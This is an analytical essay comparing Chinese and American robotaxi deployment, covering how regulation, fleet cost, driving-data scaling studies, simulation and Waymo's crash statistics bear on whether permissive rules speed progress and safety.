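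China's lead is much wider outside the taxi business. According to ChinaTalk, more than 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles were reportedly working in over 100 Chinese city zones by the end of 2024, while American companies had only road pilots and a few thousand slow pavement robots.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Companies' counts of "autonomous miles" mix driving with and without a human supervisor in the car. SCSP got its totals by adding up the latest public mileage from each large company, leaving out companies that had published none. However, Baidu has reported 190 million driverless kilometres (118 million miles) for Apollo Go alone. If both that figure and SCSP's total for China were right, only 31 million miles would remain for Apollo Go's supervised driving and every other Chinese company, which is hard to believe. SCSP probably used an older or narrower figure for Apollo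 Go, in which case it understated China's lead at the time.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish how many had a supervisor on board. Three months earlier, Tesla had put its unsupervised total at just over one million, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). Most of the 10 million miles were therefore probably supervised.

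Official figures can mislead too, because California's total covers only testing permits and leaves out companies that have moved on to paid service. Companies with testing permits drove about 4.5 million miles in the state in the year to November 2024, half the previous year's total, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nearly nine-tenths of those miles had a safety driver. Yet Waymo tripled its weekly paid trips, from 50,000 to 150,000, between May and October 2024.

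ChinaTalk estimated between a third and a half of the rides in its Chinese total. It used a published figure of 17 million for Apollo Go and calculated the rest. For WeRide, it multiplied 1,000 cars by 10 to 25 trips a day over a full year, which gives too high a figure if the fleet was still growing that year.

A robotaxi ride in Wuhan also differs from one in San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith took several of each in early 2025 and compares them in *Comparing Robotaxis*. Apollo Go picked passengers up only at fixed points, so parts of its service area were nearly two kilometres from a stop, whereas Waymo came within about a minute's walk of any address. When an Apollo Go car needed help, a person in a support centre steered and braked it remotely, while Waymo's staff could only advise the car. People therefore drove some of Apollo Go's "driverless" miles remotely. But Smith's Apollo Go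 trips seemed to involve harder driving, including on crowded motorways, which Waymo did not appear to be using in San Francisco at the time.

Miles can also rise while rides fall. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18% more than in the previous quarter, but gave 3% fewer rides. No rider was on board for 47.9% of those miles, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Hubbard suspects that Waymo's fleet grew faster than demand, or that its cars were preparing new areas for service. An empty car still collects driving data, so miles are probably the better measure for premise 2, and rides the better measure of whether a market exists.

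### Cheap cars, money and willing passengers

A Chinese robotaxi costs about $40,000, while estimates for a Waymo car range from $130,000 to $200,000. ChinaTalk attributes $40,000 to $50,000 of the Waymo car's cost to sensors, which Waymo makes itself. With $5 billion, Waymo could buy 25,000 to 38,000 cars at its estimated cost, or 125,000 at the Chinese price.

The price difference matters most for companies with less money. Pony.ai had revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter and an operating loss of $68.7 million. Its current fleet would cost about $110 million at $40,000 a car and $360 million at Waymo's lowest price. Even at the lower price, it relies on partners to pay for some of the cars. Without cheap vehicles, China would probably have one large robotaxi company rather than three.

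Chinese robotaxis are cheap mainly because of subsidies and suppliers. Chinese companies control about 90% of the world market for lidar, the laser sensors on most driverless cars, and two of them, CATL and BYD, supply over half of the world's electric-car batteries. Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its newest self-driving kit by 70%, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). American companies cannot import finished Chinese robotaxis because a federal rule bars cars with Chinese software on national security grounds. American trade and security law therefore raises the cost of a fleet, but faster permits would not make Waymo's cars cheaper.

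The United States has the advantage in funding. At the start of 2026 the Chinese lead was about 1,300 cars, which Waymo could have closed by buying cars for $170 million to $260 million. Waymo can borrow $5 billion, so neither vehicle prices nor a lack of capital can have held it back. It may have grown slowly because it wanted to be sure of its software, or because it was waiting for its next vehicle. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it now hopes to reach 8,000 cars by the end of December, which would double its fleet in about ten weeks. If it gets anywhere near that under rules that have barely changed, the rules can't have been the main reason for the gap.

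Chinese fleets have also grown while earning little at home. WeRide earned more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue abroad in the third quarter, although only about a quarter of its robotaxis were in the Middle East, its largest foreign market. That revenue may include cars sold to foreign partners, but each of its cars in China still earns very little, and a company can only keep adding such cars while investors and city governments are patient. WeRide reports that each car in its Guangzhou service now covers its costs, and Pony.ai has reached the same point in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Neither company has made a profit overall.

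Public acceptance probably matters less than the surveys suggest. It is about twice as high in China as in the United States, but Waymo still provides half a million rides a week in the United States. A fleet of a few thousand cars needs only an enthusiastic minority of riders. Smith generally paid at least as much for a Waymo as for an Uber, whereas Apollo Go was usually cheaper than Didi, the main Chinese ride-hailing service. Low acceptance could start to limit demand when companies run tens of thousands of cars. The empty miles in California might be an early sign of that, although weak summer demand would produce the same pattern.

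Opposition from drivers is a disadvantage for China. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 37 in every 1,000 Chinese people drive trucks, drive for ride-hailing services or deliver food, compared with 20 in every 1,000 Americans. The estimate is consistent with the protests in Wuhan.

### California against Arizona and Texas

Comparing places within one country avoids most of these problems. Waymo uses much the same cars, software and money in every state, so differences between its cities should be better evidence of the rules' effects than differences between Waymo and Baidu.

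Waymo's fleet sizes do not suggest that looser rules produced more driverless driving. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026) cites a September estimate by Bloomberg that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin. Well over half of these cars were in California. Phoenix had a head start of almost three years, and its operating area is about as large as San Francisco's (both roughly 900 square kilometres), but it has fewer than half as many cars.

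Waymo presumably operates where demand for taxis is high. San Francisco and Los Angeles are dense, rich and short of parking, so the company can accept a slow permit process to enter those markets. Arizona's light rules did not increase demand for taxis in Phoenix.

Waymo learned to run a driverless service near Phoenix before it charged for driverless rides in San Francisco. If California's regulators approved those rides partly because of Waymo's record in Arizona, then Arizona's loose rules contributed to California's driverless miles, which weakens the comparison between the two states. In that case, a country might need only one permissive region for its companies to get started. That version of premise 1 is consistent with what has happened in the United States, but testing it would require knowing what Waymo would have done if Arizona had been strict.

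Strict rules seem to cause some delay. In mid-August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, including San Diego. Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks later, on 1 September, so it was probably ready and waiting for the permit. Still, it opened in Tampa and Denver on the same day, so the wait did not leave San Diego far behind those cities. Three of the five areas where Waymo enlarged its service this autumn were in California, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The other two, Nashville and Orlando, are much smaller markets.

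Texas may be catching up. Bloomberg's figures imply about 500 Waymo cars in four Texas cities in early September, well below the 1,321 on the state register in November. Cars not yet in service probably account for some of the difference.

Tesla's growth in Texas fits premise 1 better. The company had a short driverless record and was only beginning to run its Austin cars without supervision in August, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). A state that required years of test results would hardly have let it carry passengers so soon. As of early December, Tesla's Cybercab was operating only in Austin and Dallas. Light entry rules may therefore matter most for companies that have not yet proved their systems, and least for Waymo, which can satisfy a strict regulator.

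But Texas law had been lenient for years before Tesla's fleet grew quickly. The number of Tesla vehicles on the state's register rose more than twentyfold between June and November, and the rules did not loosen in that time. Part of the rise may only reflect paperwork, because the register was new in June. Most of it must come from changes at Tesla, which had started to build Cybercabs in quantity and had become confident enough to remove the supervisors.

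### Wuhan and the more cautious Chinese cities

California publishes counts of rides and miles. The comparison between Chinese cities has to rest on service areas, dates and what the companies report.

Wuhan is the usual example of a bold city. Its pilot zones started small and now cover the whole city, according to ChinaTalk. When Smith visited, Apollo Go already served large areas at all hours, including motorways and the airport, though not the central business district. Two years earlier, he had taken only short rides in a small area of Beijing. Baidu is based in Beijing, and the local government's caution may well explain why the company built its showcase elsewhere. But Lin and colleagues also credited infrastructure and business models for Apollo Go's growth in Wuhan, and we can't tell from one city how much of that growth was due to the rules.

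Better evidence comes from cities that changed their rules while a company was already there. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai got a new operating licence in April 2026. By November it had joined two separate zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Waymo's in Phoenix. In Shenzhen, Apollo Go's fully driverless orders rose by about 170% in the third quarter, when the city's revised rules took effect. Growth followed permission within months in both cities, and within weeks in San Diego. Chinese limits on growth therefore seem to hold companies back.

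The size of the effect is harder to judge. Apollo Go may have started from a low base in Shenzhen, and it might have added cars that summer anyway. Officials also tend to approve a company when it is ready to expand, so the permit and the growth would coincide even if the permit were a formality. The delay is easier to attribute to the rules, because nobody in San Diego could pay for a driverless Waymo ride before the August approval, however ready the cars were.

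## What more driving data does for a driving system

More driving data makes a driving system better, but each extra hour helps less than the one before. On the clearest published curve, a data lead as large as China's at the start of 2026 improves accuracy by less than 1%. Rare events are a better argument for premise 2, because a fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter some of them. But companies can now simulate many such events. Tesla has also collected billions of miles under human supervision, yet its cars still drive unsupervised only in a few small zones.

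### From the road to a software update

Robotaxi companies improve their software mainly by finding moments when a car drove badly and training on them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describe the steps. Each car logs what its sensors detect and how it responds. An AI model that Waymo calls the Critic searches the logs for faults, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking, and riders and residents report others. Other models label the objects in each scene and generate a better way of handling it.

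Waymo trains large models on these corrected examples, then uses those models to train smaller ones that can run on a car's computer. The new version drives through simulated scenes while the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo sends the new version to the fleet only after a safety review.

The software also learns without new road miles, through reinforcement learning in simulation, where it receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad driving. Progress therefore depends on a company's simulator and computing power as well as its fleet. Regulators reduce the data a company can log when they limit its fleet size, and they delay software updates when they require approval for them.

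None of this shows how much an extra mile adds. Two research teams tried to measure that in 2025.

### NVIDIA's curve

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained one simple driving model on ten datasets, each twice as large as the one before, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The model used camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The researchers measured the distance between its last predicted point and the car's actual position at that moment. This is an open-loop test, in which the model's predictions have no effect on what happens next.

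The results fit a data scaling law, a curve that relates error to the amount of training data:

y = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

Here x is the number of hours and y is the error as a fraction of the error after 16 hours. The constant 0.543 is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The other term shrinks by about 24% each time the data doubles.

| Hours of driving | Error | Gain over 8,192 hours |
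|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.581 | |
| 11,469 (1.4 times as many) | 0.577 | 0.8% |
| 16,384 (twice as many) | 0.572 | 1.6% |
| 81,920 (ten times as many) | 0.558 | 3.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.543 | 6.6% |

By SCSP's totals, China led in miles by 1.4 to 1, which on this curve makes the error 0.8% smaller. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% gain over their best result would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% gain about 29,000, and a 5% gain about 273,000, or 33 times the data they had.

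Even these estimates are probably optimistic. When the team fitted the curve to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that reaching a certain error would take 4,793 hours of data. It actually took 8,192.

Real fleets are much further along the curve. At the average speed in Waymo's training data, about 12.5 miles an hour, 106 million miles is about 8.5 million hours. At that scale, a 1.4-to-1 lead is worth less than 0.1% on the curve. This extrapolates the curve a thousand times beyond its data, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the returns should be smaller than the table suggests.

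A larger model also made up for a lack of data. When Naumann and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, it reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. Making the model 70% bigger had the same effect as using 2.7 times the data, far more than the Chinese lead. A follower that is short of miles therefore has another way to catch up, as long as its cars' computers can run the larger model, though the leader can build a bigger model too.

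NVIDIA's model was deliberately simple, so its curve may understate what a better one would gain. The average also mostly reflects lane keeping, which made up 91.8% of the data. The final error was 88 cm for lane keeping but larger for the harder manoeuvres, at 1.54 m for lane changes and 1.73 m for turns.

The team then ran closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what happens next. They measured how far a simulated car drove before leaving the road in two highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about 1 km as they added more. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, and neither did enlarging the part of the model that plans the path.

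Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation. A model that copies good drivers is trained on few examples of a car that has drifted out of its lane, so after a small mistake it is in a situation it has never learned to handle. Additional recordings of good driving also contain few such situations. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding examples of recovery or training the model in a closed loop.

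### Waymo's larger study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of Waymo driving, about 55 times as much as NVIDIA had. The data covered 5.6 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in about ten days. Human safety drivers did all the driving, so the study does not measure what driverless operation adds, and a company could have collected the same data in a country that bans driverless cars.

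The team trained 84 models at seven levels of computing power. Each model received a description of the road, the traffic lights and the nearby road users, rather than camera images, and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The error fell as a power of the computing budget, down to a floor that the researchers could not fully explain.

They also found that with ten times the computing power, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as big, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Premise 2 gets some support because, with the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Driving models therefore need much more data for their size, and Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that collecting more data may matter more in driving than in language.

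The models also learned from watching other vehicles. The team trained them only on the movements of traffic around Waymo's cars, then tested them on the Waymo cars themselves. Ten observed miles helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. If that holds for recordings from other vehicles, a company could learn a fair amount from sensors on ordinary cars, without a robotaxi permit.

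For the closed-loop test, the researchers gave each model a route and ran it through 30-second simulated scenarios in which some of the traffic could react to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing budget grew, whereas NVIDIA's distance between failures had stopped improving.

Baniodeh and colleagues explain why earlier studies found no such link. Those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training goal, while Waymo varied only the scale. This does not account for NVIDIA's result, because NVIDIA also kept one design and changed the amount of data. The difference probably comes from the tests and the models:

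- NVIDIA's model depended on camera images, which look different in a simulator. Waymo's received a description of the scene, which changes much less. NVIDIA's attempt to correct for this failed, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
- NVIDIA let small steering errors build up until the car left the road. Waymo's car made a new plan ten times a second and chose a typical one from 128 candidates, which should cancel many small errors.
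- Waymo increased the model, the data and the computing power together, while NVIDIA's closed-loop models stayed fairly small.
- Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure measure how far the car's progress departs from a human's, and the models had trained to copy humans. A fall in collisions alone would have been stronger evidence.

How much a driving system gains from more data also depends on the design of its model. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, reports that designs that do well in open-loop tests often fail to drive robustly in closed-loop tests. The paper's own design kept improving with more data, even though it learned only by imitation. So a company with an unsuitable design could double its fleet and see hardly any improvement on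 the road.

### Rare events

Average error is a poor guide to how safe a robotaxi is. A car that follows its lane a centimetre more closely is not much safer, and it may still drive badly when it meets something new. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, as summarized by Baniodeh and colleagues, found large gains from raising the share of rare scenarios in the training data. Large fleets are valuable mainly because they meet such scenarios more often.

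If an event happens at random, on average once every 500 million miles, a fleet that has driven m million miles has encountered it at least once with probability 1 − e^(−m/500). For SCSP's totals of 149 million Chinese miles and 106 million American miles, the probabilities are 26% and 19%.

The gap is smaller for common events, because both fleets have almost certainly met them, and for extremely rare ones, because probably neither has. For an event that occurs once in 50 million miles, the larger fleet has a 95% chance of having met it and the smaller fleet 88%. For one that occurs once in 5 billion miles, the chances are about 3% and 2%. With these mileage totals, the lead adds at most about 12 percentage points to the chance of having met any given event.

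But there are many kinds of rare event. If 1,000 different kinds each happened once in 500 million miles, the Chinese fleet would have encountered about 258 of them and the American fleet about 191. That 35% advantage is much larger than the 0.8% advantage in average error, and I think it is the strongest argument for premise 2. The Chinese fleet would still have missed nearly three-quarters of the kinds, so the ability to handle unfamiliar situations may be worth more than experience of more kinds of event.

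The calculation also treats each country as a single fleet, although Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are competitors and each learns mainly from its own cars. Most American driverless miles belong to Waymo, which had logged 270 million by CleanTechnica's latest report and has now passed the 242 million autonomous miles of Baidu's Apollo Go. At those totals, Waymo has a 42% chance of having encountered the same event, and Apollo Go has a 38% chance. So China, which led on total miles at the start of the year, does not have the most experienced company.

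A smaller fleet may also have met events that a larger one has not, simply because it drives on different roads.

### Simulation in place of road miles

A company can try to simulate events its cars have not met on the road. In November 2026 Baidu introduced Apollo World, which generates camera and laser-sensor data for a virtual city where cars and pedestrians react to the robotaxi. It can produce up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in about three years, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

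Each new version of Baidu's driving model takes more than 700,000 km of road testing on average, according to *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026). One test car would take about 21 years to cover that distance, while the simulator would take one week at full speed. Baidu hopes to cut much of this road testing, which would reduce the advantage of a country that makes road testing easy.

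However, Apollo Go's cars drove some 370,000 km a day in the third quarter, nearly four times the simulator's maximum. The simulator's advantage is that engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like and test software before it reaches a car. Baidu also trained Apollo World on more than a billion selected frames of driving data, presumably from its own cars. If so, driving on real roads helped Baidu build the simulator, and a newcomer could not simply copy it.

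Waymo relies heavily on simulation. It has simulated tens of billions of miles, at least a hundred for every real one. In February 2026 it introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general model from its sister company Google DeepMind that learned from a huge collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can produce situations such as a tornado, an elephant or a car driving the wrong way, including some that Waymo's fleet has never met. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and laser data that a Waymo car would have recorded at the same spot.

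This weakens the argument from rare events, because the simulator learned much of what it can generate from general video rather than from robotaxis. NVIDIA has built a similar simulator, OmniDreams, on its own general model. If suppliers sell such tools widely, a company in a strict country could practise on simulated rare events before it had a fleet.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far simulated practice can replace recorded driving. They trained one model to imitate drivers in nine-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset. Its gains flattened after about 20,000 scenes, or roughly 50 hours of driving. A second model, which learned by trial and error in simulation from at most 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions than the first. The researchers left out scenes with traffic lights and overpasses, so the test was easier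 than city driving.

Even with more training, the models had a serious weakness: in near-collisions, they detected the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected a model's internal prediction of where the other vehicle would go, its own plan became safer. The models could respond sensibly to danger but failed to predict it. Companies therefore probably need scenarios that require anticipation, whether real or simulated, more than they need more hours of driving data.

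Waymo argues that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can replace driverless miles. A safety driver may take over before an unusual situation has fully developed, while a driverless car has to handle all of it. A simulator may leave out situations its makers did not think of.

Waymo has a commercial reason to make this claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour its own head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still provide a faster route. Waymo's scaling study found steady improvement from safety-driver data alone. The study didn't test driverless data, so it doesn't refute the claim, but nobody has yet published a measurement that supports it either.

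### Tesla's ten billion supervised miles

Tesla offers the best test of whether volume alone is enough. Its customers use a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026). Elon Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of road data. Tesla passed that total by 4 May 2026, and by late April its customers were adding about 29 million miles a day (新浪汽车, *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑*, 2026).

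Tesla's unsupervised driving is small by comparison. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July, according to Compton (2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), and nearly 2 million by the end of September, a distance Tesla's customers cover in less than two hours at the spring rate.

In October Tesla put off unsupervised driving in customers' cars until the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners will be adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars will drive unsupervised only where that service operates, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). In October the service covered small parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads.

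Waymo needed much less data to reach the same stage. According to Kothari's account of the company's history, it had driven fewer than 10 million autonomous miles on public roads when it first drove without a human, in late 2017. Tesla had driven more than a thousand times as many supervised miles when its unsupervised total was still in the hundreds of thousands.

The comparison is imperfect because the two companies use different designs. Waymo combines cameras with laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and wants a car that can drive almost anywhere. Tesla's slower progress may be due to its sensors or its broader goal rather than its data. But if data volume were enough, Tesla's ten billion miles should have made up for much of the difference.

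Supervised miles probably teach a driving system less than you would expect from their number. Waymo calls the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, notes that Tesla trains on data from cars whose owners remain legally responsible for the driving. When an owner takes over, the log records what the human did next but not what the car would have done. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and most of their driving is presumably as uneventful as NVIDIA's.

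The data may still help Tesla expand. Its unsupervised total grew about eightfold in the third quarter, and experience of ordinary roads across a whole country might let it enter new cities with less preparation than Waymo needs. If Tesla opened large areas quickly, including motorways, without more accidents, that would be good evidence of this, but its zones are still too small to tell.

Carmakers can collect supervised (Level 2) miles in both China and the United States without a robotaxi permit. If enough of those miles were sufficient, robotaxi rules would hardly affect who learns fastest. If Waymo is right that driverless miles are the valuable ones, what matters is permission to remove the human driver. Waymo has 270 million driverless miles, compared with Apollo Go's 149 million.

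## What deployment shows about safety

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets, but it is much less clear that deployment made them that safe. Their injury crash rate was already about 80% below the human rate after 7 million driverless miles, and it is 82% below after 271 million. Under premise 3, we would expect more improvement than that. Outsiders can't check whether other companies' cars became safer with deployment, because none of Waymo's rivals publishes its crashes and miles driven in enough detail.

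### Why a test fleet cannot prove safety

Fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to tell whether a car's good record reflects safety or luck. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

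Suppose a car is exactly as deadly as the average human driver. Its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of completing n miles is that number to the power n. A clean record gives 95% confidence that the fleet is better than this when a human-level fleet would have had only a 5% chance of the same luck:

(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

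A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to that of human drivers.

Showing that a car seldom injures people takes much less driving, because injuries are more common than deaths. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula a company would need about 4 million injury-free miles to show that its cars do no worse. It can drive that far before launch, but not far enough to show that its cars seldom kill people.

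In the RAND newspaper commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. A regulator who wants proof of safety before allowing a large fleet is asking for evidence that only a large fleet can produce. This is a good argument for deployment as a way to find out how safe the cars are, but premise 3 makes the stronger claim that driving improves them.

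Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its current rate of 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in early July. Apollo Go, with 149 million driverless miles, is a little over halfway to that distance. But the formula gives 275 million only for a record with no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

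Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) found no fatal crash in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and the end of 2024. Waymo now counts deaths together with serious injuries and says its vehicles have not driven far enough to test deaths separately. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

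The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi service. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 fatal crashes involving human drivers over 222 billion miles on the surface streets of Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June. If Waymo had been in one or none, its rate would be lower by a statistically significant margin, while two would fall just short of significance. Waymo's record is therefore almost long enough to be informative about deaths.

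However, many versions of the software drove those miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers should price robotaxis, treats each release as a sudden change in risk. Waymo's car posed a different risk in mid-2024 than in mid-2023. At today's pace, Waymo would have to drive one version for about 16 months without a death to test it against RAND's standard. That would fall to about 100 days with the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, if each drove 135 miles a day.

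### RAND's case for releasing early

In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, asked how good a driverless car should be before regulators let people buy it. They simulated 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars reach 80% of miles faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The full study, *The Enemy of Good*, also tests releasing cars once they are 75%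 safer than the average human driver. Early release saved more lives in the near term in most of the study's scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

The model assumes premise 3 is true. Kalra and Groves assume that cars become safer faster the more miles they drive on varied roads and in varied weather, and the result depends heavily on that improvement. Cars that stayed 10% safer and drove 80% of all miles would prevent 8% of road deaths, about 3,000 a year at the 2016 toll. Cars that were 90% safer would prevent about 27,000. If the early cars never improved, they would save very roughly 100,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than the policy of waiting. The 1.1 million figure therefore follows from the learning assumption and can't be evidence for it.

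Early release can also lead to more deaths in other ways. Cheap robotaxis may lead people to travel more, and a car that is only 10% safer causes more deaths once it adds more than about 11% to the miles traveled. For a car with 82% fewer crashes, travel would have to rise more than fivefold. A government might also admit cars that are still worse than human drivers. In a 2016 commentary, Kalra accepted that this would cause more crashes at first, in the hope that the cars would then improve quickly enough to make up for them.

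The third danger is a public backlash, which Kalra said could "grind the industry to a halt". In the two futures above, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of a permanent shutdown exceeds about 47%, assuming waiting carries no such risk. A temporary shutdown would do less damage, so backlash alone probably doesn't reverse the result. Kalra nevertheless thought the right threshold for release was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse co-founded the driverless vehicle company Nuro, and RAND says neither influenced the work.

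Regulators have not really faced RAND's choice with Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles. By that measure, Waymo had passed the 75% threshold with less than 3% of the driverless miles it has now.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record of any robotaxi company. To compare its cars with human drivers, it starts from police records of human crashes in the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury figure, because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which the car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a proper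 space. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the largest of which covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo now applies it to newer data.

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The reductions in injury crashes vary a good deal by type:

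| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as charts, but they can be estimated from the crash counts. For all injury crashes, the 95% interval is a reduction of about 79% to 85%, ignoring uncertainty in the human benchmark. The headline figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected, so its interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

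Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the narrative of every reported Level 4 crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. They then compared Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, over 50 million miles, with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas.

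Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the interval for that result includes no difference. Waymo's result for crashes with cyclists was slightly worse than the human one, but it was based on three crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

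Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their estimates of the human crash rate differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and focuses on the dense streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes, and they include Oakland and other parts of the region. This probably helps explain why they found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the gap may also reflect differences in what people report to the police.

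Waymo's injury rate is 55% lower than the IIHS figure for human drivers, even though Waymo's rate includes injuries that nobody would have reported and the IIHS figure leaves such injuries out. This comparison deliberately disadvantages Waymo, so it gives a lower bound on the difference.

Streetsblog's headline calls the human benchmark "way too low" because the average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. Waymo says it can't build a benchmark of sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If removing the bad drivers eliminated half of all human injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 64%. If the human rate were also as low as the IIHS figure, the reduction would shrink to about 10%. That last estimate combines two worst-case assumptions, but it shows that the size of Waymo's advantage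 depends on which human drivers it is compared with.

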